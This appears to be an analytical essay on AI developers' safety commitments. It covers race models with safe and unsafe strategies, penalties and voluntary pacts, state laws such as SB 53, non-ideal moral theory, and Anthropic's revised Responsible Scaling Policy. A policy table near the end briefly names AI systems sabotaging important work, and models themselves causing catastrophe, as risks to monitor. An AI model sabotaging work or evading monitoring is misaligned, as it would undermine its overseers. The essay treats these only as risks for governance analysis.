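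In the simplest version, a developer is either always safe or always unsafe. One hundred developers race in pairs, and now and then one of them compares its average payoff with another's. It copies the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*βd*)), where *d* is how much more the other earns and *β* is how strongly payoffs guide imitation. At *β* = 0 the probability is 1/2 whatever the payoffs, and at high values developers almost always copy a better earner and ignore a worse one. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. This is so rare that a new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next trial, so most of the time everyone uses the same strategy.

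Selection favours safe work if a safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population more easily than an unsafe newcomer takes over a safe one. In a large population, this holds when safe work is risk dominant, meaning that its payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe rival add up to more than those of unsafe work. Equivalently, a company that thought its rival equally likely to play safe or unsafe would choose to play safe.

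### Two thresholds

In a short race for a huge prize, the prize per round, *B*/*W*, is much larger than the market income, so the other terms hardly matter. The average payoffs per round, in units of *B*/*W*, are then as follows.

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *p*)*s* | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 |

Two safe developers tie and split the prize after *W* rounds. An unsafe developer needs only *W*/*s* rounds, so it earns the prize at *s* times the rate if it avoids disaster.

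Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, which gives

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Selection favours safe work if 1/2 + 0 > (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2. The right-hand side is 3(1 − *p*)*s*/2, so the condition is

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, the thresholds are 1/3 and 7/9, matching the 0.33 and 0.78 that Han and colleagues give. With the small terms included and their values of *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *W* = 100 and *B* = 10,000, the exact thresholds are about 0.34 and 0.78.

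At risks above 0.78, called the compliance zone, safe work spreads without any help. Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, developers work unsafely and earn more than if they all worked safely. In the dilemma zone between them, all developers would be better off working safely, but unsafe work takes over. The lower part of this zone is a prisoner's dilemma, and the part above about 0.67 is an assurance game. Unsafe work still spreads in the assurance game because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

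Retaliation doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues added a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. The thresholds stayed the same because the race ends before retaliation can hurt the unsafe developer much.

### Punishing everyone who takes risks

A follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, adds developers that always work safely and punish a rival after it has worked unsafely. Punishing slows both the rival and the punisher. A company might punish a rival by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share research with it.

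Even very wasteful punishment can work here. Suppose the punisher loses as much speed as the rival does. If the loss is enough to stop the rival, nobody wins the prize, and selection favours the punisher over the unsafe developer throughout the dilemma zone. If the rival loses only three-quarters of its speed, the punisher stops and the rival still wins, but after about 264 rounds instead of 67. The model's payoffs then imply that the upper threshold falls from 0.78 to about 0.56.

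Punishment that slows the punisher a little and its rival a lot does harm in the innovation zone. If a safe developer cuts its own speed from 1 to 0.7 to reduce an unsafe rival's from 1.5 to 0.5, the safe developer wins. Safe development then spreads even where the risk of disaster is close to zero and two unsafe developers would earn 50% more than two safe ones. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in the dilemma zone, but it would need to know the speed advantage of unsafe development and the risk of disaster while the technology was still new.

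Rewards don't have this problem. A developer that speeds up a safe partner by *g* and slows itself by *k* lowers the upper threshold to 1 − (1 + *g* − *k*)/(3*s*), if *g* is greater than *k*. But rewarders stay rare, because safe developers that accept help without giving any do better than those that give it. Han and colleagues recommend rewards where the risk is unknown and punishment where it is clearly high.

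The innovation zone may partly result from averaging payoffs per round, which makes a prize that arrives in two-thirds of the time worth one and a half times as much. Averaging makes sense for developers that go straight on to another race of the same kind. If there is only one prize, and it is worth the same whenever it arrives, total payoffs are a better measure. Two safe developers then get half the prize each and two unsafe ones get (1 − *p*)/2 of it each, so safe work is collectively better at any risk above zero. The innovation zone disappears, and the argument against punishing risk-taking there no longer applies.

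### A pact before the race

Another way to avoid over-regulation is to punish unsafe work only by developers who promised to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a stage before the race in which two developers each accept or refuse a pact to work safely in every round. Neither has the role of proposer. The pact holds only if both accept; otherwise, both may work unsafely without punishment. If both accept and one cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down. The model also allows for a small cost of committing.

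When partners do the punishing, there are five strategies.

| Strategy | Accepts the pact? | With a pact | Without a pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe, and punishes cheats | Unsafe |
| Partner who never punishes | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe loner | No | – | Safe |

In a population of punishers and open risk-takers where committing is free, a punisher who meets an open risk-taker forms no pact, so both work unsafely and earn the same. Two punishers work safely and earn 1/2 each, while two open risk-takers earn (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each. Punishers therefore do better exactly when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. The pact lowers the value of *p* above which safe work spreads from 0.78 to 0.33, which is also the value above which safe work is collectively better. Below 0.33 the open risk-takers do better, and nobody punishes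 them because they never promised anything. The penalty is there to stop cheats from exploiting the pact.

The simulations support this. Han and colleagues kept the earlier values of *b*, *c*, *W* and *B*, with *s* = 1.5, *β* = 1 and 100 developers. Open risk-takers dominated when the risk was low, punishers when it was intermediate and safe loners when it was high. Without the pact, punishment that slowed the target severely and the punisher only slightly suppressed risk-taking in much of the innovation zone, while inefficient punishment left unsafe work common in much of the dilemma zone. The pact improved both results, though some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the target. The pattern was the same at *β* = 0.1 and *β* = 10.

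Punishment by an institution gave similar results. Han and colleagues suggest the European Union or the United Nations as the institution, which slows cheats by either 1 or 0.5. Developers no longer punish cheats at a loss to themselves, so the punisher strategy drops out. The smaller penalty worked less well in the dilemma zone. When there was no pact and the institution punished all unsafe work, it over-regulated in the innovation zone, though less so with the smaller penalty. In a short later summary, *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, Han, Santos and colleagues compare no sanctions, sanctions on all unsafe work and sanctions only after a pledge, and favour the last.

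The title of the 2021 paper could mislead, because few existing voluntary commitments look like this pact. The White House and Seoul promises apply whatever rivals do, whereas the pact binds a developer only if its rival also accepts. A developer that works safely even when its rival openly takes risks loses the prize to that rival, and the threshold in a contest between these two strategies is again 0.78. A footnote in the paper reports similar safety outcomes when players stay safe without a pact. But the captions of the matching charts describe a different change, in which the players who would have cheated work safely instead, so it is unclear what this check shows.

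### Who is harmed, who sees and who pays

In all these models, the disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues report that the short-race thresholds stay the same if the other racers share the loss, but none of the models includes harm to people outside the race. The same was true of the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, and of its extension to more than two companies in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

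This matters a great deal for the lower threshold. Suppose each disaster costs outsiders *h* times what it costs the developer. Safe work is then better for society as a whole if

*p* > (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*).

With *s* = 1.5 and *h* = 9, the threshold falls from 33 percent to about 3 percent. Developers don't bear the extra harm, so their own incentives don't change. If the risk of disaster is 10 percent, society is better off if they work safely, but they earn more by refusing the pact. An institution that punishes only developers who join the pact and break it can't punish them for refusing. The claim that voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes in every short race therefore holds only if outcomes are judged by the developers' interests alone.

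The pact model also assumes that every breach is detected and penalised. The baseline model includes a chance of detection, but a developer that is caught loses only that round's market income and can still win the prize. In a short race, detection hardly matters, even if the developer also loses its market income in every later round. In a very long race, where market income outweighs the prize, detection matters a lot. With the same values of *b*, *c* and *s*, and a 50 percent chance of detection each round, selection favours safe work at any risk of disaster. If that risk is below a third, developers may be more careful than is in their joint interest, since they would earn more together from unsafe work.

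A penalty in a short race has to cost a noticeable share of the prize. Suppose an unsafe developer always pays a fine *F*, whether or not it wins. Putting the fine into the risk-dominance test shows that safe work spreads if

*F*/*B* > 3(1 − *p*)/4 − 1/(4*s*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 1.5, the fine must be at least 13 percent of the prize. Any chance of escaping detection would raise that figure.

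Someone also has to bear the cost of punishment. When partners punish cheaters, a developer that accepts the pact but never punishes benefits from other developers' efforts without contributing. If this makes punishers scarce, developers can again gain by cheating. An institution removes this problem in the model, partly because it operates at no cost and never makes a mistake. Han and colleagues leave the institution's costs to future work.

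More competitors make the dilemma worse. A single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the safe ones, and larger groups are more likely to contain one. Han and colleagues found that the dilemma zone grows with the number of developers and that the compliance zone disappears. At *s* = 1.5, extending the risk-dominance calculation gives an upper threshold of about 0.88 for three developers and 0.94 for five, while the lower threshold stays at 0.33. The pact model covers only pairs. With five developers, it isn't obvious whether one refusal should release the other four. Releasing them lets one reckless company undo the pact, but if they stay bound, they may lose to that company.

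People may not behave like the imitators in the model either. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants chose unsafe work equally often at maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, although these fall on either side of the 0.78 threshold. The two games differ in length and in how they count payoffs, so the experiment doesn't test the model directly, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact thresholds. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races and ignore the social context of AI development. If several products can succeed side by side, a company loses less by keeping its promise.

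### Rules that reach only part of the industry

Penalties can also backfire because of whom they cover. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's system for a particular use, such as medical screening. The two are business partners, not rivals. The developer first brings the system to some level of safety, and the specialist can then raise it. Each one's cost is the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version, they split revenue equal to the final level of safety.

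With an equal revenue split and no regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5 and each makes a profit of 0.1875. If the law requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist will do all the work rather than give up the business. Final safety then falls to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245 and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, at worst by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version of the model, some weak minimum lowers safety under any revenue split, unless one party takes all the revenue.

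Regulating both has the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each makes 0.25. An agreement alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would make more by stopping at 0.75. The law makes the specialist's promise credible, so both companies have reason to ask for it. The result assumes that customers pay for safety and that penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance. It shows that companies may want to face penalties themselves, though it doesn't cover races between developers.

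### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's Senate Bill 53 has backed safety frameworks with penalties since 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, or begun to train one on that scale, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that these companies must publish and follow a framework describing, among other things, how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and use outside assessors, but they still choose the thresholds and safeguards themselves. The law penalises a company for breaking its framework but does little to stop the company from changing it, which only requires publishing the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

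Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million. If the prize in the example above were $10 billion, the fine needed to make safe work spread would be about $1.3 billion, more than 1,300 times the maximum for one violation. The Attorney General might find many violations, and an official finding of breach could cost a company far more in lost customers than the fine. Still, the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release.

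New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law whose framework requirements begin in 2028. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

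The future of these state laws is uncertain. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called federal inaction combined with pressure on the states "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). A month after the law took effect, he said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness. SB 53 remains in force, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

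A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher argues that this has already happened. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The more detailed promises stayed in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic kept voluntary. Gallagher considers the law's penalties far too small, and writes from the perspective of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them.

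The timing fits that explanation, but this is only one case, and a fine of at most $1 million seems too small to explain Anthropic's decision. Anthropic may have worried more about a public finding of breach, or wanted to be free to revise its detailed policy without answering to a regulator. SB 53 could also apply to claims in a voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

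The pact model suggests a more basic reason to expect modest frameworks. A developer accepts the pact because otherwise its rival won't work safely, and the penalty merely makes that exchange reliable. SB 53 offers no such exchange, because a company that writes a demanding framework takes on a legal risk while its rivals remain free to write weak ones. A company can't refuse to publish a framework, but it can publish one that commits it to little, which has much the same effect as refusing the pact.

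Legal minimum standards would limit this. Gallagher points to financial accounting, where companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against. Gallagher also reports the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees it as a strength of SB 53 that it doesn't prescribe standards, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. His objection resembles Han's worry about over-regulation, since whoever sets a minimum has to judge the risk in advance.

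## Non-ideal theory: what to do when others do not comply

Game theory can predict that a company will break its promise once its rival has, but it can't settle whether the company ought to. Political philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades. Non-ideal theory is the part of political philosophy about what to do when others don't do their part, or when circumstances are too bad for anyone to do what justice would normally require. The philosophers quoted below write about drowning children, refugees and unwritten book reviews. They don't apply their arguments to AI developers, so doing that here is an inference.

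### Rawls's distinction

The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished ideal from non-ideal theory in his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*. In ideal theory, one works out the principles of a just society by assuming that nearly everyone follows them (strict compliance) and that the society has the wealth, education and skills to put them into practice (favourable conditions). Non-ideal theory deals with cases where either assumption fails. Strict compliance fails when some of those to whom a rule applies don't follow it, which is called partial compliance.

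Non-compliance and unfavourable conditions call for different remedies. *First steps toward a nonideal theory of justice* (2014) treats them as separate branches of non-ideal theory, and also reports the philosopher A. John Simmons's distinction between deliberate and unfortunate non-compliance. A developer that skips a safety test to meet a launch date is deliberately failing to comply, and a fine might change its behaviour. If a developer can't run the test because nobody has yet invented a reliable one, the conditions are unfavourable and the remedy is better science.

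Many critics think that Rawls avoided the problem of noncompliance by assuming that everyone complies. David Schmidtz, for example, argues that anyone who chooses a principle also chooses a compliance problem, and so can't leave compliance until later. Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, replies that Rawls did care whether people would comply. Rawls wanted principles that people could follow without giving up their fundamental interests, and was willing to replace principles that failed this test. He also thought that, as in an assurance game, people want to do their part only if they know that others are doing theirs, so a role of the law is to provide this assurance.

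According to Moen, Rawls assumed full compliance in order to work out each person's fair share, which is how much each would have to contribute if everyone contributed. May (2021) gives a different explanation in *Why Strict Compliance?*. Members of a genuinely cooperative scheme can demand that the other members follow its rules, so May argues that one must work out the rules assuming that everyone will follow them. May contrasts workers who answer to one another with workers who answer only to their managers. It is unclear which group the Seoul signatories resemble. If they answer only to governments and the public, one signatory has no special standing to complain when another breaks its word.

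### Fair shares and slack

Suppose ten children are drowning in a pond and ten adults are standing beside it. Each adult ought to save one child, but nine of them walk away. How many children must the last adult save?

Most people would say the last adult should rescue all ten, if possible. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* calls the reasoning behind this the "makes-no-difference view". On this view, the adult's duty is the same whether the other nine chose to leave or a fallen tree blocked their way. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can easily accept it. So can people who think morality limits how much anyone must sacrifice, as long as ten rescues don't demand too much of the last adult.

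Liam Murphy disagrees, at least about duties of beneficence, which are duties to help. In his view, such a duty belongs to the whole group of people who could help, and each member owes only what their share would be if everyone contributed. When some people do nothing, the others don't owe more, because then the people who do their share would also have to make up for those who don't. Moen finds a similar limit in Rawls, along with the practical worry that when many people don't contribute, contributors get less out of the arrangement and may stop contributing too if they must also put more in.

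Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise several objections to Murphy's view. Even if the duty belongs to the group, the shares could be recalculated whenever someone leaves, so that if five adults walk away, the remaining five must save two children each. To avoid this, Murphy has to fix the shares at a particular moment. But if the adults arrive at the pond one by one, any choice of moment seems arbitrary. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, the other nine no longer have to save anyone, so what a person owes does depend on what others do. Kugelberg and Stemplowska conclude that when some people won't help, meeting urgent needs may require accepting unfairness. Murphy himself allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies.

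Suppose four AI developers each agree to pay $25 million a year for a shared team of outside testers, and two drop out. On Murphy's view, the other two still owe $25 million each, so half the budget is missing. On the opposing view, they owe $50 million each if they can reasonably afford it. The smaller figure would be hard to defend if half a team could do no useful testing, since the two companies would then be paying for nothing.

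Murphy's fair-share argument covers duties to help, which Kugelberg and Stemplowska contrast with duties not to harm, which each person has individually. The most important safety promises, such as a promise to hold back a dangerous model, look more like duties not to harm. A rival's release of a dangerous model doesn't entitle a company to release one too, just as one factory can't justify polluting a river by pointing to another that does. The fair-share argument may therefore limit what a company owes towards joint efforts, such as research on defences, but it doesn't weaken the company's duty to put safeguards on its own products. A company could still argue that its model would do little extra harm because a rival's already offers the same abilities, but that is a claim about the size of the harm, not about fairness.

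### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

If the best outcome requires several things at once and one of them is unavailable, aiming for as many of the others as possible can be a mistake. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956, in what is known as the general theory of the second best. Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate it with an example from the philosopher David Estlund. One pill cures a patient's pain but causes nausea that is worse than the pain, and a second pill prevents the nausea. Taking both is best, but if the second pill is unavailable, the patient is better off taking neither than taking only the first.

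Restraint by AI developers can work in the same way. Suppose two companies have five million users each. The careful company's model causes 1 unit of expected harm per million users, and its rival's model causes 3. If both companies held back their models until they had better safeguards, there would be no harm, but the rival refuses. If both release, the total expected harm is 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20. If only the careful company holds back, some of its users give up on AI and the rest switch to the rival.

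| Careful company's users who switch | Both release | Only the careful company holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 6 × 3 = 18 |
| 80% | 20 | 9 × 3 = 27 |

The careful company's restraint lowers total harm in the first row and raises it in the second. More generally, suppose the careful company causes harm *a* per user, its rival causes harm *b* per user, and a share *f* of the careful company's users switch to the rival. For each user the company had, restraint removes *a* and adds *fb*, so total harm falls only if *f* is less than *a*/*b*. In this example, total harm falls only if fewer than a third of the company's users switch.

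The best available choice may also include measures that would be unnecessary in the ideal case. Suppose the careful company releases its model but also gives its rival safeguards, which nobody would have needed if both companies had held back. If the safeguards cut the rival's harm from 3 to 2 per million users, total harm is 5 + 10 = 15, lower than either figure in the second row.

Anthropic has used this kind of argument to explain why it no longer promises to stop alone. The argument depends on accurate estimates, and a company that wants to release has a reason to judge its own model favorably. If the careful company is wrong and its model causes 3 units of harm per million users, just like its rival's, total harm is 30 if it releases and 27 if it holds back, even if 80 percent of its users switch. In this simple model, restraint can raise total harm only if the company that holds back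 is safer than its rival. Two companies could both use the argument to justify releasing if each believes it is the safer one.

The table also assumes that the rival never changes its mind. If the careful company's restraint might persuade the rival to hold back too, total harm in the second row is either 27 or zero. Holding back then lowers expected harm if the chance of persuading the rival is above 7/27, or about 26 percent. The theory of the second best implies that the effects of restraint have to be worked out again when a rival gives it up, not that the company should give it up too.

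### Whether anyone needs a picture of the ideal

The company in this example can compare 18 with 20 without thinking about what a perfectly safe industry would look like. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar point about justice in 2009. He argued that knowing the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world doesn't help us decide whether a Picasso is better than a Dalí. Likewise, to make a society more just, people need to compare the options they have. Sen thought a theory of the perfectly just society was unnecessary for this and could be a distraction.

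Rawls claimed that the ideal helps to identify the most urgent injustices, which are the ones furthest from it, and gives reformers something to aim for.

The theory of the second best is a problem for the first use. When only one of the two companies holds back, the industry is in one sense closer to the ideal in which both do, yet harm may rise from 20 to 27. Measuring distance from the ideal in units of harm would avoid this, but then the measure of harm would be enough to rank the options, and the ideal would be redundant. Rawls admitted that his idea of distance was extremely rough and relied heavily on intuition.

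Kugelberg and Stemplowska defend a more limited use. To measure the harm non-compliance causes, we have to compare the actual outcome with what would have happened if everyone had complied. If the careful company would have waited had its rival agreed to wait, the rival's refusal caused 20 units of harm. This figure is relevant to whether the rival owes compensation, though it doesn't settle who should pay for the damage.

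A long-term goal can also help people choose between two reforms that both look like improvements. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe a choice between encouraging private schools to share resources with state schools and moving state-school money from buildings to teachers. Someone who eventually wants no private schools has reason to be wary of the first. In AI, a testing body run by the leading companies might be quicker to set up than a public inspectorate but harder to replace later. People who want independent inspection in the long run might therefore prefer to start with the inspectorate, even if it does less good in its first year.

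Nobody knows much about the best long-run arrangement, and the answer may change as the technology does. A reformer who accepts a loss now for a distant goal may later find that the goal was wrong. Moen is also sceptical, because people find ways to exploit the rules that others derive from an ideal, and because enforcing a fair division of burdens can leave everyone worse off. He would still use the ideal as a guide to how much institutions can fairly ask of each person, but would weigh it against other values.

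Sen seems right that we can compare two safety policies without a complete theory of the ideal AI industry. But Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that a full-compliance theory can be much narrower. It only has to describe what would happen if everyone followed a particular rule. Anyone proposing a rule should consider this, because people might follow it.

### Promising less because one expects to fail

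Kugelberg and Stemplowska distinguish non-compliance by others, which is the case discussed so far, from the case in which the people a rule is meant for are likely to break it themselves. Just war theory, for example, covers how a state that intends to obey the rules should respond to an attacker that doesn't. Some of the debate about Covid restrictions, by contrast, was about what to ask of people who would be tempted to carry on as usual. A company can decide its own future conduct, though it has to take its rival's largely as given.

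The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made famous in 1986. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student gets an excellent job offer. If she declines, the student finds a less helpful reader and gets a mediocre offer. If she agrees but never writes them, the student gets no offer. The professor can write the comments, but she would not write them even if she agreed to.

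Actualists say she should decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing would. Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

A company deciding what to promise can be in the same position. Suppose it could promise either to delay releasing its models until outside experts approve the safeguards, or only to publish its test results. The strong promise is worth 10 to society if the company keeps it and 0 if it doesn't, perhaps because governments rely on the promise and take no precautions of their own. The weak promise is worth 6, and the company would certainly keep it. If the company knows it would break the strong promise, an actualist would tell it to make the weak one.

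Real companies are rarely certain whether they would keep the strong promise. If a company would keep it with probability *k*, the promise has an expected value of 10*k* and is the better choice if *k* is above 60 percent. This threshold also depends on how bad a broken promise is. If the company would build some of the safeguards before giving up, so that a broken promise is worth 4, the threshold falls to about 33 percent. A company that expects to break the strong promise may therefore still do more good by making it.

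Jackson and Pargetter didn't think the professor was blameless, though actualism may seem to let unreliable people off too easily, since the less someone can be trusted, the less they have to promise. In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they accept that he ought to say no, and also that he ought to say yes and then write. He can't do both, but they argue that he can still do everything he ought to. He ought to say no only because he wouldn't write if he said yes, so if he did say yes and write, he would no longer be obliged to say no. In another passage, quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they add that the options one should compare depend on the exact question. Whether to sign a promise is a different question from whether to sign it and keep it. A company that makes only the weak promise may have answered the first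 correctly while failing to do what it should on the second.

Estlund gives a more general reason why unwillingness is no excuse. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), he accepts for the sake of argument that people aren't required to do what they can't do, but denies that this covers what they won't do or can't bring themselves to do. He counts a person as able to do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. In his example, Bill can't bring himself to take out his rubbish. Estlund argues that Bill is still able to do it and still required to, and that this would be true even if everyone were like Bill. David Wiens has challenged the claim that people can still do what they can't bring themselves to do, and Estlund defends it in *Reply to Wiens* (2015).

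By Estlund's test, a company that says competition leaves it no choice is usually able to wait, because the release would not happen if its managers cancelled it. The test is harder to apply if investors would replace the managers and release the model anyway. The managers might then be unable to stop the release, but the investors could, so the company as a whole could too. A company might have a better excuse if waiting would ruin it, but that excuse depends on how much a company can be morally required to sacrifice, and it needs evidence of how much waiting would harm the company.

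Estlund's argument doesn't show that the company should make the strong promise. He leaves open whether Professor Procrastinate should accept, and he agrees that a practical proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. But he argues that their behaviour can still be wrong. A company can therefore be right to choose the weaker promise and still be at fault for being unwilling to keep the stronger one.

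Who makes the excuse also matters. Kugelberg and Stemplowska describe G. A. Cohen's criticism of the claim that high pay for talented people is necessary to help the poor. Cohen argued that it may be necessary from an employer's point of view, but not from that of the talented people, who could do the same work for less. He compared them to kidnappers who demand a ransom. A regulator could similarly accept a weak commitment because companies would break a stronger one, but a company that gives this reason for its own weak commitment is treating its own choice as something outside its control.

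### What a safety framework would have to settle

Procrastinate could also agree to review the paper and ask a colleague to make sure she does it, an option the story leaves out. Similarly, a company that doubts its own resolve can give an outside body the power to block a release, or sign a contract that makes breaking its promise expensive. Such arrangements are especially useful for companies because the people who make a promise may have left by the time it comes due. A company's framework could therefore require it, before weakening a promise, to explain whether it doubts its rivals or itself and, if it doubts itself, what it has done to make keeping the promise more likely.

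When a rival's conduct really is the problem, the framework has to specify which of the company's duties that conduct can change. The duty to contribute to a shared testing programme is an obvious candidate, but the duty to guard against harm from the company's own model is a much weaker one. If the company wants to relax those safeguards because its users would otherwise go somewhere more dangerous, it needs estimates of its own model's risk, the rival's risk and how many users would switch. It also matters who makes those estimates and whether anyone outside the company can challenge them before the release.

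The problem of when to fix people's shares also arises here. A company could set its obligations when it publishes the framework, or revise them as rivals start and stop complying. If it lowers its standards when a rival drops out, it should also say what would make it raise them again. Clauses that depend on rivals' conduct can raise standards as well as lower them, but only if they are written to do both. The framework could also say what the company would do if every major developer agreed to the same rule. Otherwise, a rival that was willing to stop could not know whether the company would stop too.

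## The argument against promising to stop alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety framework appeared to commit the company to stop if it couldn't make its models safe, even if its rivals carried on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment, citing the likely behaviour of rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting, defended the change in a long post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and critics replied at length in the comments. The post and comments show in detail how a company reasons when it expects only partial compliance.

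### What Anthropic withdrew

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) retained Anthropic's 2023 promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, includes filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and protections against model theft. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people generally understood that they would have to keep out state-backed hackers. If a model became dangerous enough to need ASL-4 or ASL-5 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would have had to pause.

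Anthropic's promise always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version went much further: Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This made the whole promise conditional in principle.

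Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do.

| What AI systems could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
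| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than Covid-19 | Extend protections of similar strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | Make the same case for well-resourced teams, probably with security against state-level thieves |
| Sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe likelier | Publish the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong case that the systems won't do this |
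| Speed up AI research so that two years of progress take one | Research much stronger security, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish the findings | Make a strong case that neither states, nor the company's own staff, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to need no help meeting its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage. But it writes that it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI that greatly speeds up research.

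The new version also changes where Anthropic starts. As GovAI points out, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters in the race model of Fernández Domingos and Han, where two players who copy each other stay safe throughout if they open safe and never become safe if they open unsafe. Anthropic's new starting point isn't "unsafe" in that sense, since the company keeps ASL-3 and may still choose to hold back. But if every developer adopted the same approach, each could wait for the others to strengthen their safeguards first.

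Anthropic has amended the policy several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect in April, and Anthropic said it makes clearer that the company may pause whenever it sees fit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps the separate industry recommendations and the appendix on competitors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons among the latest changes.

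### Whose risk counts

Anthropic first argues in its policy that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one company pauses and the rest carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

A pause by one developer would not necessarily raise total risk, even though that risk depends on every developer. As the earlier example of two companies showed, the effect depends on how dangerous the rival is and how many users switch to it. The policy contains no estimates of either. But if Anthropic ever concludes that the industry's risk is high and goes ahead partly because rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, it must publish a report on what it knows about its rivals' abilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to warn the public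 and seek regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

These requirements make the premise testable, but hard to test. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic finds it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have, or even what their unreleased models can do. Other companies therefore hold most of the data needed to determine whether a pause lowers total risk.

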